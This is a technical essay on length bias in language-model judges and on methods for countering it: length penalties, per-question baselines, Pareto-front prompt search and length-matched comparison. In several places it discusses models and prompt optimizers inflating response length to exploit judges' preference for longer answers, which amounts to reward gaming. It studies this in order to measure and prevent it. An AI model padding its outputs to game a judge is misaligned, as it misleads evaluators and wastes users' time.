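The clearest example of a judge used with a penalty on response length is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). During one stage of training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A generative reward model, which is a language model trained to judge responses, compared them in pairs and rated each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. To save computation, NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours. Each response came first in one comparison and second in the other, and its score was the average of its two ratings.

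Responses quickly became longer during training, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge didn't read. NVIDIA's researchers therefore distinguish this growth from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. The model was apparently using more computation to earn better ratings, though most of the prompts didn't call for much reasoning. A length penalty on the visible answer alone would have missed most of this growth.

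The researchers added a term that compares each response with the others in its group:

(longest − ℓ) / (longest − shortest)

This value equals 1 for the shortest response and 0 for the longest. The program subtracts the group's average, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the judge's rating. It does this separately for the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer. A response that is shortest on both therefore gains one point relative to a response that is longest on both.

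The program can also award half a point for the shortest reasoning and another half point for the shortest answer. A response qualifies for either bonus only if its rating from the judge is at or above the 80th percentile of its group.

During training, verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. The researchers don't break this figure down into reasoning and answers, so we can't tell how much the rule shortened the text the judge read. They also don't report a run without the bonuses.

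The quality condition applies to the bonuses but not to the main term. Suppose a vague response rated 3.0 has the shortest reasoning and answer, and a thorough response rated 3.8 has the longest. The main term gives the vague response an advantage of 1.0, so its total score is 0.2 higher. If the judge is biased towards longer responses, that bias may offset some of that advantage.

A relative penalty has an advantage over a fixed penalty per token when a hard question needs long answers from every candidate, because it doesn't penalize the length they share. But the penalty per token depends on the spread of lengths within the group. If answers range from 300 to 800 tokens, each extra token lowers the score by 0.001 points. If they range from 300 to 305, each lowers it by 0.1. One very long response widens the range, so it almost removes the penalty for length differences among the others.

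In a prompt optimizer that compares only two prompts at a time, as Xiang and colleagues' does, this penalty would always give the shorter response the whole advantage, even if it is shorter by a single word. Dividing the difference in length by a fixed length, such as the average response length at the start of the search, would make the advantage proportional to the difference. The designer would still need a lower limit on length, since a relative rule keeps favouring shorter responses however short they have become.

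### Rubric scores with a length adjustment

Some medical benchmarks use a judge with a rubric. For each of the 525 conversations with clinicians in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, doctors wrote weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not. A longer response has more chances to meet them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the benchmark's length adjustment as a deduction of 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000 on a score from 0 to 1, or 2.9 points per thousand extra characters on a 100-point scale. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the same adjustment works in both directions, so a response of under 2,000 characters gains points.

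The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model, trained it partly on rubric scores from a judge. In the last stage of that training, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with no term for length. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, KMed-31B scored 41.87 without hidden reasoning, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.59. After the length adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.21. At the published rate, these changes imply average responses of about 7,700 characters for KMed-31B and 1,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

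The KMed-31B paper reports the unadjusted scores in its main comparison and the adjusted ones in an appendix. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health benchmarks, reports the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. Readers who compare models across papers therefore have to check which score each paper uses.

Rubric rewards don't always lead to longer responses. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with a set of reusable rubrics reduced the average answer length from 683 tokens to 364. With human-written rubrics, the average was 425. The researchers add that short responses can still exploit a reward in other ways.

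#### Tuning a system to the adjusted score

Cruz and Rey-Blanco changed their own diagnostic system to suit the penalty. They told the model that writes the final response to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and they used a checking step to trim the main text to 3,000. The instructions also listed what to cut, such as preambles, and what to keep, such as drug doses and warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the adjusted score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272. That rise is less than half the estimated standard deviation of 0.023, so it could be due to chance.

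If the adjustment works in both directions, the shorter responses avoided about 0.047 of penalty. The adjusted score rose by only 0.011, so the score before adjustment must have fallen by about 0.036. The responses apparently lost some of the points the doctors had asked for, despite the instruction to cut only surplus words, but the lower penalty more than made up for the loss.

The paper reports the results from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, inconsistently. A footnote describes a rise from 0.6585 to 0.6771, but the table of versions gives 0.6771 for the longer responses and 0.6585 for the shorter ones. The rest of the paper agrees with the table. A fall would also fit the loss of content that the GPT-5.4 scores imply.

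In an analysis by length, responses under 2,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. If these averages are unadjusted, going from 2,500 to 4,500 characters adds 0.03 to the score but incurs 0.059 in penalties. The drop below 2,000 characters is a reason not to push length down much further, although some of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

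#### Paying for length or for coverage

A length adjustment is fair only if the judge gives credit for words that add nothing. Longer answers do score higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge and found that answers rose 1.3 places in the ranking with a doubling in length. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) presents evidence that judges with rubrics may be rewarding coverage. Within a question, length and score correlated at 0.60 to 0.74 for all six judges in that study. If judges were rewarding length itself, a model that habitually writes more should also score higher overall, but three sets of answers of about 230 characters averaged 0.875 and three sets of about 520 characters averaged 0.868.

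A different model wrote each group of answers in this comparison, so a length bonus could have hidden a difference in quality. The answers were also far shorter than those on HealthBench Professional. Despite these limits, the result shows why a designer shouldn't take the slope of score against length as the size of the bias.

Changing length deliberately gives a better estimate. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed responses to the same clinical cases, measured how the score changed with length, and used the slope to adjust the scores of ten models. The researchers call the result a sensitivity analysis because they estimated the slope from only two models. They also note that the slope combines the effects of length and content, since a request for detail changes both. Adjusting for the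 whole slope would therefore penalize useful detail too, a fault it would share with the covariance method from genetic programming. Soumik's padded pairs come closer to isolating the effect of length, because they add words but no facts.

The doubling result is also a reason to doubt that the penalty per character should be constant. If each doubling earns the same bonus, going from 4,000 to 8,000 characters gains the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but the linear penalty for it is four times as large. A penalty per character set for typical responses would then be too low for short ones and too high for long ones. A penalty on the logarithm of length would fit better.

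### Excess over a sufficient answer

A single threshold for every question, such as 2,000 characters, is far too high when the right response is one word. YapBench, introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, sets a separate baseline for each of its 304 prompts. The baseline is the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. The prompts fall into three groups: unclear messages that need a brief clarifying question, factual questions with short answers, and programming tasks that need a single line of code.

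For each response, YapBench calculates

YapScore = max(0, response length − baseline length),

with both lengths in characters. If the question is the capital of Australia and the baseline is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 characters too many. To sum up a model, the benchmark takes the median excess in each group of prompts and averages the three medians. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by about a factor of ten.

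Subtracting λ times this measure from a judge's score would work as a threshold penalty, with a threshold suited to each question. It would penalize any filler the model added, but wouldn't reward the model for cutting into a sufficient answer. The penalty would have to accompany a score for quality, because YapBench deliberately leaves correctness out, and a wrong reply such as "Sydney" has an excess of zero.

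The median is a poor choice for a search, however. If a prompt produces excesses of 0, 0 and 5,000 characters on three questions, the median is zero and the third response adds no penalty, whereas the mean is about 1,667. YapBench uses medians so that a few extreme responses don't dominate its comparison of models, but an optimizer should avoid those responses.

The larger obstacle is writing the baselines. YapBench removed or rewrote prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, and for advice or an essay they would probably disagree every time. A designer with a few dozen such questions could ask several people to write brief but adequate answers and use the average length as T. That threshold would be rough, so λ should be low enough that a response with more to add can exceed it and still score well.

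## Keeping several prompts at different lengths

A length penalty requires the designer to set λ before the search, when nobody knows how much accuracy another hundred tokens will add. The alternative is to keep the whole Pareto front, including any prompts that a linear penalty would miss, and let the user choose a prompt at the end.

### Dominance

One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both score and cost and strictly better on one of them. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto front. Büssing and colleagues illustrate this with four prompts, A to D, for labeling sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective with Mistral-3.2-24B, a mid-sized open model. Their optimizer, MO-CAPO, found A, B and C in one search. CAPO, which penalizes prompt length at a fixed rate, found D.

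| Prompt | Worked examples in the prompt | Test accuracy | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 64.0% | $9.35 |
| B | 1 | 76.2% | $14.35 |
| C | 3 | 89.0% | $26.62 |
| D | 5 | 87.2% | $31.36 |

C dominates D because it is more accurate and costs less. None of A, B and C dominates another, since each gain in accuracy comes at a higher cost. A search that keeps the front would therefore keep those three and drop D. This is a single example, and over three runs on the same task and model, CAPO's best prompts averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for MO-CAPO.

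The user still has to choose λ by deciding how much accuracy is worth, but can now see the options first. For a million calls, going from A to B costs 41 cents per percentage point gained, and going from B to C costs 96 cents. Someone willing to pay up to 50 cents a point should choose B.

### What MO-CAPO counts as cost

MO-CAPO calculates the cost of a call as

w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

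and averages it over the questions. Input tokens include the question as well as the prompt. The weights are prices per million tokens, averaged over the companies that offer each model. For Qwen3-30B they are $0.11 for input and $0.41 for output, so an output token costs almost four times as much as an input token. For GPT-5.2 Pro it costs eight times as much.

Counting both input and output tokens can reverse a cost ranking based on prompt length. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, Büssing and colleagues print the most and least accurate prompts from a search with Qwen3-30B. Their costs imply that the more accurate prompt is longer, at about 218 input tokens per call compared with 141. But the longer prompt included an instruction to return only compact code without commentary, and its answers averaged about 55 tokens, compared with 91 for the shorter prompt. A million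 calls therefore cost $46.63 with the longer prompt and $52.65 with the shorter one.

The output weight had much less effect on the search than the input weight. When Büssing and colleagues set the input weight to zero, input tokens more than doubled on GSM8K and more than tripled on the subjectivity task. Setting the output weight to zero raised output by only about 1% on GSM8K. Output rose by about 40% on the subjectivity task, but results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the increase. The optimizer can add and remove examples directly, but it can change response length only through the wording of the prompt. Longer responses also earn no credit on these tasks. The output weight would probably matter much more with a judge that rewards length.

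### How MO-CAPO allots its evaluations

Like CAPO, MO-CAPO runs fewer tests by working through its 300 development questions in blocks of 30. It first tests ten prompts on one random block and puts the undominated ones on a provisional front.

In each round, the program writes four new prompts with CAPO's merging and rephrasing steps. It prefers parents from the provisional front and, among those, prompts with few neighbours of similar score and cost. It tests each new prompt on one block and compares it with the nearest prompt on the front, using the same questions. If the nearest prompt dominates the new one, the program stops testing the new prompt, which can still become a parent. Otherwise, the program tests it on more blocks and repeats the comparison whenever the new prompt's results dominate its own earlier ones.

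Once a new prompt has been tested on every block that all the front's members have completed, it joins the front unless one of them dominates it. The program also drops any member that the new prompt dominates. It then tests the member with the fewest results on another block, so the evidence behind the front grows as the search goes on. Comparing a new prompt only with its nearest neighbour lowers the risk of rejecting a good prompt over bad luck on a few questions.

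### Results on four tasks and three models

The tasks were news topics, subjectivity, school mathematics and MBPP. The score was accuracy or, for MBPP, the share of program tests passed, so scoring did not involve a judge. The baseline used NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary method for optimizing several objectives, with the same cost formula and ways of writing prompts as MO-CAPO. It tested every prompt on all 300 questions. MO-CAPO used about three blocks per prompt on average, which let it try up to 5.7 times as many prompts within the same budget of 7.5 million tokens.

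To compare the fronts, Büssing and colleagues sampled 500 preferences between accuracy and cost. For each preference, they picked the prompt that scored best on the development questions, then measured how well it served that preference on 500 test questions. MO-CAPO had the best average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the baseline did in 3. The unoptimized instructions did best in the remaining one, news topics with Mistral.

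Four of the eight wins were very narrow, by 0.001 to 0.005 on a measure that varied by at least that much between runs. The clearest win was on MBPP with GPT-OSS-120B, where MO-CAPO scored 0.144 and the baseline 0.306 (lower is better). MO-CAPO's speed advantage is more convincing, since it often came close to its final result before using 4 million tokens. Keeping a front did not noticeably reduce the highest accuracy, as MO-CAPO's most accurate prompts did not differ significantly from those of CAPO or GEPA.

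### Why a front may not hold on new questions

A prompt can reach the front by luck. Suppose one prompt would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly and a more expensive one 79%, so the cheaper prompt dominates. If the two make errors independently, the expensive prompt scores higher on 300 development questions about 38% of the time, and the search then keeps both. The MBPP pair shows the same problem. The search kept both prompts, although on the reported figures the shorter one is less accurate (35.3% compared with 37.9%) and more expensive.

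Büssing and colleagues measure this effect with hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all combinations of score and cost that a set of prompts matches or beats, out to a fixed reference point. They retest the kept prompts on the test questions and calculate this area twice. The optimistic version uses the prompts that no other kept prompt dominates in the retest. The pessimistic version uses only prompts that dominate no other kept prompt, as if the user had chosen unluckily. The difference between the two areas is the approximation gap.

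Suppose a search kept all four prompts in the table above, and the reference point is 50% accuracy at $40. The optimistic version uses A, B and C, which cover an area of 913. The pessimistic version uses A, B and D, which cover 837. The gap is 76, or about 8% of the optimistic area.

Most of the gaps in the experiments were small, except on news topics and MBPP. MO-CAPO's pessimistic area was larger than the baseline's optimistic area in 5 of the 12 combinations, and the reverse was true in one. But a small gap doesn't prove that a front is good, because a front with a single prompt always has a gap of zero. It is safer to test the kept prompts on fresh questions and drop any that another prompt now dominates before offering the user a choice.

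### Equal accuracy with fewer tokens

*MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) also used NSGA-II, with accuracy and prompt length as the objectives. GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts, and two smaller models used them to label Portuguese film reviews as positive or negative. Each search kept ten prompts and ran for ten generations. Each generation, it sorted parents and offspring by dominance and broke ties by the distance between neighbours. The baseline generated prompts the same way but selected them by accuracy alone.

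With the model Sabiazinho-3, both searches found a prompt that labelled 97% of the reviews correctly. The baseline's prompt had 16 tokens and MOPrompt's had 11, or 31% fewer. In English, the shorter prompt is "Determine whether the review is positive or negative." Both searches used GPT-4o mini with an instruction to write short prompts, so the difference in length probably comes from how they select prompts. With Gemma-2B, the reduction was larger, but accuracy was lower. MOPrompt's best prompt without examples had 12 tokens and scored 85%, while the baseline's had 19 and scored 87%.

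The 31% saving is five tokens. The count leaves out the review, which can run to hundreds of words, so the saving per call is negligible. Câmara and colleagues also used the same 100 reviews for the search and the final scores, so nobody knows whether these fronts hold on new reviews. In some runs the fronts contained few prompts because GPT-4o mini kept producing similar wording.

### How many candidates a front needs

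A Pareto front is of little use if the candidates are all alike. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) added Pareto selection to GEPA with three objectives: accuracy, prompt length and safety. Singh tested it with GPT-4o mini on hard arithmetic problems, using 30 for training and 50 for testing. Average accuracy was 39.3% with three candidates per round and 55.6% with five. According to Singh, three candidates tend to have nearly the same accuracy, which gives selection little basis for choosing between them, while five vary enough for the front to be informative.

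The evidence for this threshold is weak. The five-candidate result comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, compared with 4.7 points over five runs with three candidates. Singh calls the result preliminary and leaves open whether performance jumps at five candidates or improves steadily as candidates are added. Five attempts per round would also be more likely than three to include a good prompt under any selection rule, and Singh didn't run GEPA with five candidates to separate this effect from that of the selection rule. Even the better result was below the starting prompt's score of 62.4%.

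### The best prompt that meets a requirement

Some users don't need a whole front because they already know their limit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, study how to find the prompt with the highest main score among those whose second score reaches a threshold τ, given a fixed pool of prompts and a limited number of tests. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a player learns which of several slot machines pays best by trying them. Each prompt is a machine, and each trial runs one prompt on a random input and records both scores.

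Their method, GENSEC, works in rounds. After each round it ranks the prompts that appear to meet the requirement by their main score. Below them it places the prompts that appear to fail, ordered by how close they come. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next round's tests on the rest. Suppose τ is 0.8 and four prompts have these invented averages after one round:

| Prompt | Main score | Second score | Rank |
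|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Q | 0.14 | 0.95 | 2 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 |
| S | 0.18 | 0.40 | 4 |

If the program keeps half the prompts, P and Q remain. R has the highest main score but is dropped because it appears to miss the requirement. If R's true second score is 0.82, the search has lost the best prompt.

The experiments tested summarization on two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and did not use a language-model judge. The main score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. The second score measured brevity. It was 1 for responses up to a lower token limit, then fell linearly to 0 at an upper limit and stayed there for longer responses. The requirement applies to the average brevity score, so it is looser than a hard cap. A prompt can average 0.8 even if one response in five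 exceeds the upper limit.

Li and colleagues compared GENSEC with giving every prompt the same number of tests. A run's score was the ROUGE-L score of the prompt it returned, or zero if that prompt's brevity was below 90% of the threshold. On XSum with Gemma-7B, 100 prompts and an average of ten tests per prompt, equal testing scored 0.044 and the two versions of GENSEC scored 0.143 and 0.147. The version that scored 0.147 uses a small neural network to predict scores from a prompt's wording, so testing one prompt also informs the estimates for similar ones.

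The method did badly on CNN/DailyMail with Gemma and 100 prompts, where no version scored above 0.088 at any test budget. With 30 or 50 prompts from the same pool, GENSEC scored 0.15 or more at the larger test budgets. The larger pool therefore probably contained suitable prompts that the search missed.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of a wrong choice, assuming that both scores depend linearly on known features of the prompt. The bound falls exponentially with the number of tests, but slowly if the best permitted prompt only just meets the requirement. When that margin is the smallest difference the search has to detect, halving it quadruples the number of tests needed for the same bound. This would be a problem with a judge that favours length, because the highest-scoring permitted prompts would produce answers just under the limit.

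A related method, GENPSI, searches the same pools for the whole Pareto front. With 100 prompts and eight to ten tests per prompt, it recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume. Testing every prompt equally recovered 80% to 85%, so choosing which prompts to test more helped much less here than in the search for a single prompt.

### What a judge does to the front

The experiments with MO-CAPO, MOPrompt and GENSEC took their scores from answer keys, program tests or word overlap. Using a language-model judge instead introduces random error and length bias into the Pareto front, and the definition of dominance determines how each affects it.

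Suppose ten candidates are equally good but produce answers of ten different lengths. Only the one with the shortest answers belongs on the front. If the judge's scores are pure noise, a candidate stays on the front whenever it outscores every shorter one. The chance is 1/2 for the second shortest, 1/3 for the third, and so on, so the front contains 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 candidates on average. If the judge instead gives each longer answer a slightly higher score, all ten stay.

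That result doesn't depend on the size of the bias, because dominance, unlike a length penalty, doesn't set how much the score must rise to justify added length. A padded candidate that scores a hundredth of a point more than the original is undominated, even if it is three times as long. In the earlier worked example, the front can therefore include both the ideal 300-word answer and the 2,000-word one that has no value to the reader. But with exact match, padding that doesn't change the answer adds length without raising the score, so the shorter version dominates.

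Padding can also lead the search to create more prompts that produce long answers. MO-CAPO prefers parents with few neighbours on the front, and a prompt whose answers are far longer than the rest has few neighbours. Its offspring may also produce long answers.

More test questions reduce the random error but not the bias. The approximation gap doesn't reveal the bias either, because the same judge would also favour padded answers on the test questions, so a front full of padding could have a gap of zero. The way a judge scores length may also change during the search. In one of Singh's runs, the language model that adjusted the scoring described longer prompts as overrated in the first round, associated 39 to 43 words with higher accuracy in the second, and favoured shorter prompts again in the third. If scores from different rounds go into the same front, such shifts can decide which prompts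 stay.

The user's final choice of prompt offers some protection if it doesn't rest on the judge's scores alone. A front usually contains only a few prompts, so a person can read answers from neighbouring ones and stop where the extra length no longer adds anything useful.

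## Comparing answers only at equal length

Length-matched comparison needs no price on length, but the program has to find or create pairs of answers that are about equally long.

### How to form the pairs

A program can run two prompts on the same questions, sort the answers into length bands such as 200 to 400 words, and have the judge compare two answers to a question only when both fall in the same band. It then averages the verdicts. Alternatively, the program can keep the answer being tested and have a model write a reference answer of similar length.

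Averaging the bands' win rates can mislead when the bands differ in size. Suppose a prompt loses all 95 comparisons in a short band and wins four of five in a long one. It has won 4% of its comparisons, but the average of the two win rates is 40%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found this weakness in a related method, which averages a model's win rate over answers longer than the reference and answers shorter than it. When they cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, its win rate under that method rose by 40.8 points. Weighting each band by its number of comparisons avoids the problem.

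Equal average lengths don't guarantee matched pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. But *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the pairs individually, in words, and found only 169 in which the two lengths were within about 15% of each other. Among the other pairs, the incorrect answer was shorter in 90 and longer in 91, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would gain nothing overall. That balance is good enough for ranking judges but not for a search, where a few verdicts decide which prompt survives each round.

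### When no answer matches

Few pairs of answers are close in length. Suppose two prompts produce answers that average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 60 words. Only about 28% of pairs will be within 30 words of each other. If one prompt's answers average 400 words instead, the share falls to 14%, and a search that tests three questions per round will have no usable pair in about 63% of rounds.

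If no two answers match in length, the program can sample more until two do, or widen the tolerance, which reintroduces some length bias. It can also ask the model for an answer of the missing length, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests for models that only write long answers. Discarding the pair takes the least compute but can bias the result.

Suppose a new prompt produces answers of the usual length to 60 easy questions and wins half of those comparisons. On 40 hard questions it produces much longer answers, which a careful reader would prefer 80% of the time. Discarding the pairs with unequal lengths gives the new prompt a win rate of 50%, but its win rate over all 100 questions should be 62%.

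Length-matched pairs can also be easier to judge than unmatched ones. In RewardBench, another test of judges, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found 365 of 1,500 pairs within the 15% band. GPT-6 picked the better answer in 97.0% of those pairs and in about 91% of the others. A general preference for length doesn't explain the gap, because in the unmatched pairs GPT-6 chose the longer answer 49.4% of the time, and the longer answer was better 49.9% of the time.

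*JudgeSense* (2026) ran into a less obvious form of this bias. People had preferred the longer answer in about 70% of the usable comparisons, so *JudgeSense* dropped 102 items to make the preferred answer the longer one in exactly half of its test items. In an earlier version, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the items in one half and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length. *JudgeSense* then balanced agreement as well. A prompt search needs a similar check, which can be as simple as recording how many pairs it discards and on which questions.

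### Splitting the win rate

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why long answers win and then developed a matching method. They worked mainly with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer. The win rate is the share of instructions for which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. A 2023 preview version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and acted as the judge.

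Hu and colleagues propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, measured as conditional entropy. It generally grows with length.

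To test the effect of desirability, GPT-4 was told to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, with entropy kept close to that of its ordinary answers. These answers won far less than half the time against the ordinary ones. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate above half. In another test, the same answer was pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information. Its win rate also fell below half.

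They then varied the amount of information. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, length seemed to help mainly because longer answers carried more information. Llama 3-8B, a much smaller judge, gave the pasted copies a much higher win rate, so it apparently rewarded length itself.

### AdapAlpaca

AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' matching method, provides five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. GPT-4 wrote them all and was instructed to keep each one within its band. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference in the same band. The table shows how the new references fared against AlpacaEval's ordinary references, which average 364 words.

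| Band | Average length in words | Win rate against the ordinary reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% |

The same model wrote all these answers, so asking it for a different length was enough to move its win rate by 50 points. The last row also exposes a weakness in the proposed split. The longest answers had the most entropy but won less often than those in the next-shorter band. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. But they defined desirability as independent of length, so the two parts are not as separate as the formula implies. The formula also adds a probability to an entropy without weighting either. It describes two reasons answers win but can't measure how much each contributed to a particular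 win.

To check the matching, 25 people with experience of language models compared answers with both kinds of reference. GPT-4 wrote the tested answers under three instructions. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and the third, called Quality Enhancement, for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction | Judge, ordinary reference | People, ordinary reference | Judge, matched reference | People, matched reference |
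|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

With ordinary references, the judge's win rates were 3 to 5 points higher than those from human raters. With matched references, the gap was about 1 point, and answers from Llama 3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B gave similar results. The last row matters most for prompt optimization, because an optimizer could easily write an instruction like that one. Under that instruction, GPT-4 scored 20 points above an even result with ordinary references and 8 points above it with matched ones.

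The concise answers won only 28% of their matched comparisons, although the same model wrote both answers. The bands are probably too wide to match answers closely in length. A 40-word answer falls in the same band as a 190-word one, and the references in that band average 146 words.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to reassess direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO tends to lengthen answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that trained models wrote longer answers, on average, than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO. The smallest model's answers grew from 204 words to 283.

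| Model size | Win rate before and after DPO, ordinary reference | Win rate before and after DPO, matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

Between 68% and 84% of the win rate's gain in percentage points remained after matching for length, so DPO had done more than lengthen the answers. Length mattered more in relative terms, since the win rate more than doubled with ordinary references but rose by only 55% to 64% with matched ones.

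Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend heavily on GPT-4, which wrote the references and judged the comparisons. They also warn that forcing a reference to a given length can change its quality. A 900-word reference for a simple question is likely to contain filler, so a long tested answer is then compared with a weaker reference.

### WildBench's tie rule

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a looser rule that needs no new references. The benchmark has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. A judge compares two answers and calls one much better or slightly better, or declares a tie. The better answer gets 1 point if it is much better and 0.5 if it is slightly better, and the other answer loses the same amount. But if the slightly better answer is more than K characters longer than the other, the program records a tie and both get zero. Lin and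 colleagues recommend K = 500.

Suppose answer A has 3,100 characters and answer B has 2,400. If the judge finds A slightly better, the result is a tie because A is 700 characters longer. If A had 2,800 characters, it would get 0.5 points. If the judge found A much better, A would get the full point at either length. If it found B slightly better, B would get 0.5 points because it is the shorter answer.

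Lin and colleagues tried thresholds of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters and no threshold, and report that 500 gave the highest correlation with human rankings of the models, though by a tiny margin. Over 14 models, the correlation was 0.976 with the 500-character rule and 0.973 without it. Over the top six models, it was 0.984 either way. The rule may matter more in a search, because these models weren't tuned to exploit the judge.

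A search could still exploit the rule by lengthening the answer in small steps. If each challenger is 450 characters longer than the current best and the judge scores it slightly higher, it wins every round, and after ten rounds the answer has grown by 4,500 characters. A fixed threshold also affects short answers differently from long ones, since adding 500 characters triples the length of a 250-character answer but lengthens a 5,000-character answer by only 10%.

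The designer must also decide what the search does after a tie. Keeping the current best stops a padded challenger from replacing it, but also keeps any padding the current best already has. If the current best is slightly better than a challenger but 700 characters longer, the tie leaves it in place. Giving every such tie to the shorter answer would remove the padding but could lose small, real improvements.

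### Matching or adjusting afterwards

Matching changes which answers the judge compares, while regression keeps the same pairs, estimates how length affected the judge's scores, and subtracts that effect afterwards. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues predict what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve relating a reward model's scores to length and subtracts it from the scores.

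Regression uses every comparison and needs no extra references, but it has to separate the judge's bias from content that is better. Huang and colleagues assume that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the method underrates them. *Play Favorites* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this. Its judges scored longer texts higher, but the link almost vanished once the researchers controlled for human scores of the same texts.

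Matching doesn't need this assumption or a formula for the effect of length. It does assume that the judge gives the same length bonus to any two texts of the same length, that the matched pairs are representative of the discarded ones, and that a model can write to a set length without writing worse.

The two methods also fail differently when lengths don't overlap. If every answer from a prompt is longer than the reference, matching finds no pairs and the designer can see the problem. Regression still produces a number by extrapolating to lengths the prompt never produced. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes a model whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters in training. Its length-adjusted win rate looked far too high compared with its score on a benchmark with known answers, and the researchers suspect this kind of extrapolation was the cause.

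Hu and colleagues present their human study as evidence against the adjusted win rate of Dubois and colleagues, which differed from people's verdicts by 24, 7 and 17 points for the three instructions in the table. But those people compared answers of unequal length, whereas the adjusted rate estimates the result at equal length. The adjusted rate differs from people's verdicts on the length-matched pairs by 6, 2 and 10 points. Matching still comes closer to people's verdicts, but by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

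A regression used in a search would also need frequent refitting, because an estimate based on early answers of 200 to 400 words is weak evidence about the 900-word answers that an optimizer may produce later.

### Matching inside a search

No published experiment appears to have run a search against a judge that compared only answers of matched length, so the end points described here are inferences. The closest evidence comes from training, where researchers have grouped answers by length to analyze a search after it finished. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) did this for a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning against a reward model, then measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On two of its three datasets, 70% to 90% of the improvement came from a shift towards longer answers. A matched search limited to the gains within groups would have shown much less progress.

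The result of a length-matched search depends on what sets the reference length. If that length is fixed, the designer has in effect chosen the answer's length in advance. Even then, the program should replace the reference text with the best answer found so far at that length, because once a prompt beats the same reference on every question, its win rate can't rise further.

If the reference length is the length of the current best answer, small increases accumulate, as in the earlier example where a 10% tolerance let an answer grow from 300 words to 778. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO responds most strongly to training pairs with large differences in length. A tight tolerance would prevent such differences within a single search round, but not gradual growth over many rounds.

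AdapAlpaca instead matches the reference's length to the candidate's, so an optimizer could change which reference it is compared with by changing the length of its answers. It would tend to settle at the length where the reference model writes worst. GPT-4's references did worse at 900 words than at 700, so a search could score higher by moving to 900 even if readers preferred a shorter answer.

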